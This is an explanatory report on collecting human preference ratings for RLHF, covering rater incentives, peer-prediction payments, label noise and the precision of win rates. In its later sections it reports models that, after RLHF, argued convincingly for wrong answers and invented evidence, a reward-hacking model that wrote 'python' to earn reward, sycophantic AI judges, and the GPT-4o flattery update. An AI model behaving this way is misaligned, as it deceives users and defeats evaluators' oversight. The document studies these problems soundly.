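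Evidence from work on AI data is more limited. When Beck and colleagues had people check suggested emission figures, a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Liu, Cai and colleagues offered everyone the same bonus in their Prolific experiment, which compared kinds of test question rather than kinds of pay. Ho and colleagues varied the payment but not the time allowed, so a team worried about deadlines would have to run its own trial.

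### Why raters aim just above the pass mark

A pass-or-fail bonus pays raters extra for scoring above a set mark. The more test questions there are, the closer raters can aim to that mark and still expect to pass. If the mark is 80% on a 25-question test, a rater needs a true accuracy of about 90% to pass 97% of the time. With 400 questions, a true accuracy of 83% gives the same chance. If a fully careful rater would get 98%, the effort rate needed is 0.83 with 25 questions and 0.69 with 400.

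In their paper on how humans help language models, Liu and colleagues work out what this costs the company. They compare two payoffs, each equal to the value of the ratings minus the rater's pay. One is the ideal payoff, which the company would get if it could observe effort directly. The other is the best payoff it can get when it sees only n checked answers. The gap between them shrinks as n grows, at a rate that depends on the type of contract:

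- Pass-or-fail bonus: the gap is proportional to 1/√(I × n × log n).
- Pay that rises steadily with the score: the gap is proportional to 1/(I × n).

I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about effort. If pay rises with the score, going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the gap to a quarter. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the same reduction requires going from 25 checks to about 240. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can close the gap faster than 1/n. These rates apply when n is large, so they don't show which contract is better at 25 checks.

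The rate is slower because, under a pass-or-fail bonus, a little extra care mainly helps raters who are close to the pass mark. This range narrows as the number of checks, n, grows. The rater settles just inside its upper edge, at a distance from the pass mark proportional to √(log n / n). Some risk of failing remains there, and a rater who dislikes risk has to be paid for bearing it.

Steadily rising pay also involves risk, because scores are partly luck. For example, a rater might have an effort rate of 0.8 and find that considering one more percent of the pairs costs her $1.60 a week in time and tiredness. On clear pairs (c̄ = 0.9), that extra care raises her expected agreement with an expert by 0.45 percentage points, so each point must be worth $3.56 to her. On harder pairs (c̄ = 0.3), it raises agreement by only 0.15 points, so each point must be worth $10.67. With 50 checks a week,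 luck would typically move her pay by about $17 on the clear pairs and $73 on the hard ones. The Fisher information is about 18 times higher for the clear pairs, so steadily rising pay needs about 18 times as many checks on the hard pairs to get equally close to the ideal.

The theorems assume that raters dislike risk, that each increase in effort is at least as burdensome as the one before, and that each further improvement in quality benefits the company no more than the last. They also assume that pay has an upper and a lower limit, that the checks are independent, that the ideal effort rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, and that the company knows enough about how burdensome raters find effort to set the right pay. If raters cared only about their average pay, steadily rising pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. If they could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort,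 the gap for a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink exponentially as checks were added. Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that effort is continuous, since a rater can always be slightly more or less careful.

The assumption that raters who don't consider a pair choose at random is more worrying for a quality team. Liu and colleagues favour paying raters for consistency on repeated pairs, but a rater who always picks the longer response would earn the maximum every week.

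The proofreading experiments are consistent with the idea that people respond to an exact target, but they don't prove it. In the threshold experiment, one group could earn a dollar by finding five mistakes, and another by finding 25% of the mistakes other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the second target was also at most five, but workers didn't know the total. Those with the vaguer target found 1.9 more mistakes on average. They may have aimed higher to be safe, although those with the exact target didn't stop reading any earlier. The experiments didn't test pay that rises steadily with quality, so they can't show whether the contract with the better theoretical rate also works better with real people.

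### Paying raters for agreeing with one another

Test questions and expert checks cost money, so some projects might prefer to pay raters for matching a colleague. Shaw, Horton and Chen had some success with payments linked to other workers' answers in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011). According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), one of the two best schemes penalised workers who disagreed with others. Each of the two schemes raised the average number of correct answers from 2.08 by almost half an answer. Those questions had correct answers, so answering correctly was an obvious way for workers who couldn't confer to match each other.

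Preference pairs often lack a ground truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but types "lynx" because a partner is unlikely to know the species. A nurse who rates the lisinopril pair faces the same choice. If she expects 70% of her colleagues to choose the long explanation, she more than doubles her chance of payment by choosing it too, whatever she thinks of the advice.

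Raters can do better still by all choosing Response 1 every time, which earns them full pay without reading anything. Lehmann cites a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues as evidence that people manipulate such payments. Participants in the experiment coordinated on untruthful answers when their pay depended on one another's reports.

Newer schemes are designed to pay raters most for honest ratings. One of them, correlated agreement, bases pay on the same comparison used earlier to detect AI copying. A rater earns a point for matching another rater on the same pair and loses one for a match across different pairs, so always choosing Response 1 earns nothing. Two careful raters who agree on 68% of pairs and would match by chance on 50% earn an average of 0.18 points per pair.

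This stops raters from colluding on a constant answer, but not from sharing a shortcut. In the earlier example, the better response was also the longer one in 60 of 100 pairs, and careful raters were right 80% of the time. If the longer response appears first half the time, correlated agreement pays as follows:

| Average points per pair | Colleagues are careful | Colleagues pick the longer response |
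|---|---|---|
| Rater is careful | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Rater picks the longer response | 0.06 | 0.50 |

When colleagues are careful, a careful rater earns three times as many points as one who takes the shortcut of judging by length. When colleagues judge by length, a careful rater earns 0.06 points and could earn 0.50 by doing the same. Both situations are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but raters earn nearly three times as many points, with less effort, when they all judge by length without reading.

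The standard theory misses this because it considers only what raters do with the judgement they have formed, such as reporting, reversing or ignoring it. Raters can instead report which response is longer, which they can all see perfectly. The team can fix the payment rule by basing deductions only on pairs where the longer response is in the same position. The shortcut then earns nothing, while careful rating still earns about 0.17 points. But the team has to know about the shortcut first, and it would need another correction if raters relied on tidy formatting or a chatbot's verdict instead.

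### Payment schemes designed for preferences

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment scheme specifically for comparisons. For three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, one rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B and a third compares C with A. If the first rater prefers A, then A is probably strong and B probably weak, so she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. The scheme therefore pays her two points if the second rater prefers C to B and deducts two if the third prefers C to A. If she prefers B, it pays her two points if the second rater prefers B to C and deducts two if the third prefers A to C.

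Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this scheme, and no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more, though raters would earn the same if they all reported the opposite of their preferences. The proof assumes that raters' choices are independent, noisy readings of one underlying order of quality, and that raters care only about average pay. Chen and colleagues also tested the scheme on real data about sushi and music preferences. Honesty paid better than misreporting, although the data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly.

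A ranking by length fits those assumptions about as well as a ranking by quality. If all three raters rank by length, each earns an average of 0.67 points. If they judge carefully and follow the true order 80% of the time, each earns an average of 0.24. The scheme can reward raters for reporting the order they see, but it can't make them look at quality.

Bonuses with a cut-off create another problem, which Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) set out to solve in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Payments based on peers' answers usually make honesty the best strategy on average, but a rater who needs to reach a cut-off may prefer to gamble. One existing scheme pays more for matches on rare labels. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a match on "unsafe" earns 20 points and a match on "safe" about 1. Honest raters who agree on "unsafe" 4% of the time and "safe" 94% of the time average about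 1.8 points per item, while someone who marks everything unsafe averages 1. But that person earns 20 points on 5% of items, compared with 4% for an honest rater, so marking everything unsafe is the better strategy if the bonus requires a 20-point match.

The simplest fix is to enter each rater in a lottery for a fixed prize, with a higher average score giving a higher chance of winning. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who wants the prize, but the reward for effort is weak. Under correlated agreement, where scores run from −1 to 1, careful raters averaging 0.18 would win 59% of the time, compared with 50% for raters who answered by flipping a coin.

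The researchers therefore propose enforced agreement for two-option questions. The scheme fixes how often each label should appear and randomly flips excess answers before comparing raters. A rater who chooses Response 1 on all 100 pairs would have 50 answers flipped and would match colleagues only by chance. But if the longer response comes first half the time, raters who always pick it already split their choices evenly, so none of their answers would be flipped and they would match one another on every pair.

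Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer-payment schemes and concluded that the evidence for them is too "sparse and weak" to recommend them yet. Most are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay, which defeats the purpose. Simpler versions have shown some promise. In a trial of 1,284 people recruited on Prolific, participants forecast more accurately when researchers paid them for predicting the answers of a separate group of skilled forecasters than when their pay didn't depend on their answers. Using a separate group also makes collusion harder, because participants can't agree on answers with the people they have to match.

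A rating project can get the same protection by paying raters when they agree with an expert on a random sample of clear pairs, as long as the raters can't tell which pairs will be checked. If the project wants each correct answer to be worth 10 cents but can check only one pair in twenty, it can pay $2 for each checked answer that is right. A rater who always picks the longer response would lose pay wherever the shorter one is better, even if every colleague did the same.

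## What faulty ratings do to a trained model

The usual test scores of a trained model are a weak safeguard against bad ratings that a team missed during collection. In one experiment, reversing a tenth of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the raters take the same shortcut, a reward model that learns it may even score better on their labels.

### Raters who missed a swapped choice

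That experiment comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which also tested whether raters notice when a page presents the response they rejected as the one they chose. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's public preference dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked them to justify their choice. In four of those ten cases, it showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

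Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed (95% interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus shining before sunrise. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

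Justifications for unnoticed swaps looked normal in length and timing, but some still described the response the person had originally chosen. Of all 200 justifications, 34.5% did this, 21% described the swapped-in response, 35.5% were too vague to match to either one, and 9% contained explicit objections. A reviewer who compared every justification with both responses could therefore have found signs of a problem in at most 43.5% of cases, those that described the original choice or contained an objection.

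The sample was small and came from one platform. The justification page also showed only one response. Professional platforms often keep both visible, which would make a swap easier to spot. Nine people who never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire, so some may have noticed and said nothing.

Wu interprets the results as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. But participants chose before the swap, so the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that asking for a justification is a poor way to catch a choice that software has recorded incorrectly. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Wu cites a real case of incorrectly recorded ratings, a scoring bug in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Only a manual inspection, months after release,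 revealed the bug.

AI judges have a different weakness, in that they often give in to pressure from users. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected, and nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But when a user correctly stated a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

### Training on swapped labels

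To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of 160,800 pairs from the same dataset, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the full set. Wu tested the models on a separate 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

Random swaps have the same effect as guessing. At an effort rate of 0.8, guessing makes about 10% of labels wrong. The table gives the equivalent effort rates and the results for the smaller model. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs where the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

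| Labels swapped | Equivalent effort rate | Fall in pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points, to chance |

The reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one, fell much faster. It halved in the smaller model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and in the larger model when 33% were.

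Random swaps affect the two measures differently because they weaken a majority without reversing it. Under the effort-rate formula, a response that 90% of careful readers prefer keeps 82% support when 10% of labels are swapped and 66% when 30% are. The same response still wins, so a reward model with enough data should still rank it first. But the reward gap that fits those percentages falls from 2.2 to 1.5 and then to 0.7. Some of the lost gap is therefore expected even from a good reward model trained on noisier labels. For a pair with 90% support, the formula alone predicts that the gap will halve when 19% of labels are swapped.

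A small fall in accuracy can also hide larger changes. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model preferred a different response from the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs. Since its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower, it must have gone from right to wrong on about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%. Some of these changes may reflect differences between training runs.

Wu's test labels were unaltered, but at a company the same raters often label both the training pairs and the test pairs. If a tenth of the test labels were also wrong, measured accuracy would fall from about 67% to 63%. The team would see the lower score but couldn't tell from it alone whether the labels were wrong or the pairs were harder.

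### Errors on close calls

Wu also compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left most of the reward signal intact, but swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. The smaller model then changed its preferred response on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after swapping the easy, large-margin pairs and 44% after swapping half of all labels.

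Labels on close calls can strongly influence a reward model, even though an error there would seem to matter least. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the fifth of pairs with the weakest preferences harmed its reward model. Reversing those labels improved performance, presumably because many of them had been wrong.

Neither result shows how much harm ordinary guessing does on hard pairs. Wu reversed every label in the low-margin group, which trained the model on the opposite of people's choices. Raters who guess would reverse only about half of those labels.

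### A score that rises without any improvement

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because developers use its scores to choose better responses or train models to write them. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu did this for 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, then scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels.

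Selecting responses with a clean reward model raised that independent score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped, and with half of them swapped, selection was effectively no better than picking a response at random. Yet the corrupted reward model's own score for the selected response kept rising with N.

That rise is almost unavoidable, because even if a reward model gave random scores from a bell curve, the highest of 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A developer therefore can't treat the score used to select a response as evidence that the response is good. The independent score in this experiment came from another reward model, so it was only a substitute for human judgement.

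### Detecting the damage

Statistical tests detected the swapped labels. One test compared five reward models trained on the original labels with five trained on swapped labels and found a difference at every swap rate, including 10%. McNemar's test, a simpler method, compares two models on the same pairs and counts how often only one of them is right. Applied to one model of each kind, it detected 10% swaps in 64% of comparisons and 20% swaps in all of them.

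A company may be unable to train several models, as the first method requires, or may lack a reference it knows to be clean, which both methods require. If the same hurried raters labelled all of the data, there is no clean model to compare with. The company could create one by paying for a carefully checked set, but the prompts and responses in the two sets would need to be similar, or the test might detect a difference in content.

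### How much random error is tolerable

Earlier experiments had suggested that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained four models on each of four preference datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. The flipped labels moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%, but usually didn't change which response scored higher.

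Reporting accuracy as a percentage of a model's best accuracy makes the losses look smaller than they are. In the worst case, a model trained on Anthropic's data kept 78.9% of its best accuracy. If that best was about 67%, as in Wu's experiment on the same dataset, its accuracy fell to about 53%, when guessing would give 50%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance in newer reward models. With a quarter of labels randomised, performance on RewardBench remained competitive at 80.4%, and with three quarters randomised it was 72.2%. Performance fell more on difficult chat and reasoning questions than on safety questions. Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, may tolerate faulty labels less well. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that the method's performance dropped rapidly as the share of flipped labels grew.

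Random rating errors mostly weaken the training signal, and more data can partly compensate. However, these errors can also make a reward model rely more on superficial features such as response length. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

### Errors that a model can exploit

Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage than random ones because a model can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this with arithmetic problems. Instead of human ratings, the researchers used a program that rewarded correct answers, and they added different kinds of error to its rewards.

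Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. In another version, the program also rewarded any answer containing the word "python", right or wrong. The model learned to write code-like text with arbitrary results, and its success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the program scored answers correctly. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less harm because the model could add it to a properly worked solution, but accuracy still stalled at 64.3%.

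The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. When the program accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, progress stalled. When it accepted only those on one side of the right answer, the program made fewer errors at first, but the model ended up worse. Some patterned errors were fairly harmless. When the program wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and then improved almost normally.

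In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and also concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Models can still tolerate only so much random error, and the limit varies. One model in the review scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, close to its 76% without errors, while another collapsed with 30% flipped.

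Human raters differ from these programs, but their shared preference for longer answers resembles the "Certainly" case, because any language model can easily write more and earn a higher reward whether or not the answer improves.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared preference

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula for a shared error. They developed it for raters whose judgement shifts under stress, a hypothesis they have not yet tested on data, but it applies equally to length. If careful raters choose a response with probability p₀, and a share f of ratings comes from people whose probability is higher by δ, the expected support is

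p̄ = p₀ + fδ

The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula. If 60% of careful readers prefer the shorter response in a pair, p₀ for the longer one is 0.4. If raters pick the longer response without reading 20% of the time, then f = 0.2 and δ = 0.6, and the longer response's share of the ratings rises to 52%. If they flip a coin in those cases instead, its share is only 42%.

The table shows how often a majority vote would choose the shorter response, as careful readers would.

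| Raters per pair | A fifth of ratings are coin flips | A fifth go to the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 46% |
| 101 | 95% | 34% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

Hiring more raters averages out random errors, but it makes a shared error, such as the one about length, more certain to affect the model. Agreement checks also miss shared errors, as in the earlier example of two raters who used the same shortcut.

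Training can then enlarge the error. Under a standard idealised model of RLHF, a reward gap of Δ multiplies the odds of writing the favoured response by exp(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to write either response. After training on careful ratings, it would write the longer one about 2% of the time. Coin flips would raise this to 4%, and the length shortcut to 69%. A real model chooses among far more than two responses, but the example shows how a narrow majority for the wrong answer can lead a model to give that answer most of the time.

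*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that, in real preference data, longer responses are over-represented among those that raters choose, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length. Some of this preference may be legitimate, since people often want detail, so correcting it afterwards is risky. Two methods that the paper discusses weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

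Adding more unchecked data doesn't reliably make up for faulty ratings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on its starting reward model, while adding checked pairs did. AI models labelled most of those extra pairs, so the result may not fully apply to human ratings.

### Tracing a fault to its source

A chatbot may be too wordy because raters used length as a shortcut or because they actually liked long answers. Wu's results add a third possibility, that raters guessed at random and the reward model defaulted to favouring length on its own. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models overcorrect and penalise length, so a chatbot can avoid wordiness even if its raters judged badly.

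A single rater has too little influence to measurably change a model's final score. If 100 raters each label 1,000 pairs and one of them guesses every time, about 500 of the 100,000 labels will be wrong, or 0.5%. If the loss in accuracy is proportional to the one Wu measured with 10% of labels wrong, accuracy falls by about 0.05 points. Even a test with 8,552 pairs has a margin of error of about one point, so retraining without that rater's labels would probably produce no detectable change. If all 100 raters took the same shortcut, removing any one of them would leave the resulting error in place.

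A vendor supplies more data, but often of a different kind. In NVIDIA's project, for example, a separate vendor handled other languages. If the finished model gave poor answers in Korean, the cause could be that vendor's raters, harder prompts or a base model that had seen too little Korean. Removing the vendor's labels would also remove most of the Korean training data. The developer could tell these explanations apart only if both vendors had rated some of the same pairs.

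Individual labels are easier to trace. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimated how a reward model's errors on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more. Labels that would increase those errors are suspicious. The researchers altered 6.6% of 15,000 labels to favour longer responses, and an altered label scored more suspicious than an unaltered one 80% of the time, compared with 71% for labels altered to favour flattery or agreement with the user.

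They also applied the method to Anthropic's original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels to recheck, but deleting every label it flagged would also discard many good ones.

The trusted set has to target a particular fault, so a team must already suspect the fault before it can build the set. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the better response was also concise. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but the 80% figure fell to 62% when they took the trusted set from a different dataset.

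A developer can trace suspicious labels to a rater or vendor only if it has records of who produced each one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the RLHF datasets available for analysis don't reliably include rater IDs and often lack detailed logs of how tasks were assigned. A developer that keeps only the prompt, the two responses and the winner may find hundreds of bad labels without being able to tell whether they came from one careless person or from everyone who worked under a particular deadline.

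## What rater scores show about a model's quality

Suppose a developer announces that raters preferred its new model, A, to a rival, B, in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. This result describes the choices of one group of people working with particular prompts, instructions and time limits. The claim that A is better than B is much broader, because it also covers other people, other prompts and usually qualities that the raters couldn't fully check.

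### From a win rate to a better model

To get from 55% to "A is better", the developer has to make several assumptions, any of which can be wrong:

- The raters judged the responses. If A's response is always longer, and a fifth of the ratings go to the longer response unread, A won only 44% of the considered ratings.
- The prompts resemble what users will ask. If A wins 455 of 700 everyday prompts but only 95 of 300 medical ones, it still wins 55% overall, but a pharmacy should look at B first.
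- The raters want what users want. A paid rater may enjoy a four-hundred-word explanation of lisinopril that a worried relative would skip.
- The raters could see what matters. A wrong dose looks much like a right one to someone who doesn't know the drug.
- Other raters and other prompts would give a similar result.
- The developer released the version it tested, and didn't pick this result out of many.

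Random guessing matters less here because it pulls the result towards 50%. If raters considered 80% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest, and A won 55% overall, then A won about 56% of the pairs they considered.

The percentage can also leave out ties. If raters choose A 440 times, B 360 times and neither 200 times, A wins 55% of the decided comparisons but only 44% of all comparisons. A win rate is relative, so A can win with a poor answer if B's is worse.

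### How precise the 55% is

If all 1,000 ratings were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. The interval would run from 51.9% to 58.1%, so A's lead would probably not be due to chance.

Now suppose that 20 raters gave 50 ratings each, and that some like A's chatty style more than others do. If the share of prompts on which a rater would choose A varies between raters with a standard deviation of 15 points, about two thirds of them would choose A between 40% and 70% of the time.

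The team should then treat the 20 people as its sample and calculate each person's share of choices for A. These shares would have a standard deviation of about 16.4 points, slightly more than 15 because each person saw only 50 pairs. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 3.7 points, and multiplying by 2.09, the appropriate constant for 20 people, gives a margin of 7.7 points. The interval now runs from 47.3% to 62.7%, so another 20 raters might well have preferred B.

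These 1,000 ratings contain about as much information as 180 independent ones. As in the trial of time limits, more ratings from the same people would barely reduce the margin of error, which would still be 7 points even if each person rated an unlimited number of pairs.

Prompts can cause the same problem. Model A might do well on recipes and badly on tax questions, so ten ratings of one prompt give a less precise estimate of the overall win rate than one rating of each of ten prompts. The table assumes that the share of people who prefer A varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

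| How the team divides 1,000 ratings | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 raters, each judging one different prompt | 3.1 points |
| 200 raters, each judging 5 different prompts | 3.6 points |
| 100 prompts, each judged by 10 different people | 6.5 points |
| 20 raters, each judging 50 different prompts | 7.7 points |
| 20 raters, all judging the same 50 prompts | 11 points |

Detecting a small lead also takes far more ratings than detecting a large one. Even if the ratings are independent, a team needs about 780 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and about 4,900 for the same chance of detecting one of 52%.

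### More items or more raters per item

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied how to divide a rating budget between more items and more raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a plain-language account of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant, where a thousand people can each try one meal or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals. They conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the team divides them well.

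The numbers come from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which simulated human labels using the patterns in real datasets, such as comments that people had marked as toxic. One simulated model gave labels with the same pattern as the people's, and the other did the same with 30% random noise mixed in. The researchers then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could detect that the first model was better.

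Measures of a model's quality include accuracy and total variation. Accuracy compares the model's most common label for each item with the most common human label. Total variation compares the full split of labels, so it distinguishes an item that 51% of people call toxic from one that 95% call toxic.

| Dataset | Accuracy: smallest budget | Raters per item | Total variation: smallest budget | Raters per item |
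|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two raters per item worked best for accuracy on four of the five datasets, but the best designs for capturing the split of opinion used at least 40.

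Some of those designs would make poor tests of a chatbot. With 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations, and with 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover one tweet. Such designs can detect a difference between two simulated models if it is similar on every item, but six conversations can't cover recipes, tax and medicine. The simulation also used labels for single items, whereas a win rate comes from comparing pairs.

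Win rates are averages, and adding prompts usually improves an average more than adding raters does. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this, at least for rankings, reporting that one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible. A team should spend its budget mainly on prompts if it wants to know which model wins, but it needs many raters per answer to find out which answers divide people.

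The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated every rating as if it came from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20, and taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The same problem arises in the example of 20 raters giving 50 ratings each.

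The number of ratings needed also depends on how much the models differ. Those figures are for a weaker model with 30% of its responses randomly altered. With 20% altered, the number needed on the toxicity data rose to 5,000. On the chatbot safety data, where the researchers could follow each rater across every conversation, even 50,000 ratings were not enough for accuracy. The advice that 1,000 ratings can be enough therefore applies to fairly large differences and well-chosen measures.

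### When approval and correctness part

More ratings make a win rate more precise, but they don't show whether the answers raters prefer are correct. Suppose an old model and a new one are each right on half of 1,000 questions, and raters approve 80% of the right answers from either. If they approve 40% of the old model's wrong answers and 60% of the new one's, total approval rises from 60% to 70%, even though the new model is no more accurate and is only more convincing when it is wrong.

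*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes two tasks in which people judged answers from models before and after RLHF. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests on it.

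| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

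Laziness doesn't explain the errors. On the passages, evaluators used their full three minutes whether they were judging the model before or after RLHF, and they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programs, they spent slightly longer judging the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A quality team checking their time records would have found no sign of a problem.

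Later work has cast doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. Their evidence is incomplete, as they acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. Even if the bugs explain why the models became more misleading, attentive people who were paid for accuracy still approved many wrong answers. But how much more misleading these models became is weak evidence about how commercial models behave.

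More recent studies also find a gap between approval and correctness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction score, while weasel words and other misleading language became more common.

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people gave correct chatbot answers an average accuracy score of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The scores varied so widely that, if they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would outscore a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 55% of the time. People's trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when they learned an answer was wrong, so they cared about accuracy but had trouble recognising it.

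In a small check of 50 responses, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found 12 that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Raters can judge accuracy if they know the subject or have time to look things up.

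### The GPT-4o update

Favourable scores can also mislead even when raters are careful and the question has no hidden factual error. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company's automated tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. It released the update because of users' positive signals, and later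 called this the wrong decision.

Users probably did like the model, as the A/B tests indicated, but it was a mistake to conclude that it was therefore good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who is told that their plan to quit a job is brilliant may give the response a thumbs-up and regret quitting a month later.

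The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of feedback. If users tend to reward agreement, training makes the model more agreeable and the tests then record the change as an improvement.

OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. That seems sensible, although one case in which the testers were right doesn't show how often they are right. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. An update that some users prefer may also not suit others, and OpenAI has said that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

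### Picking the best score on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also get a misleading score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose a company tests 27 versions, each exactly as good as a rival, with 1,000 independent ratings per version. The best of the 27 would win about 53.2% of its comparisons on average. There is about an even chance that at least one would appear significantly better than the rival by the usual 95% standard.

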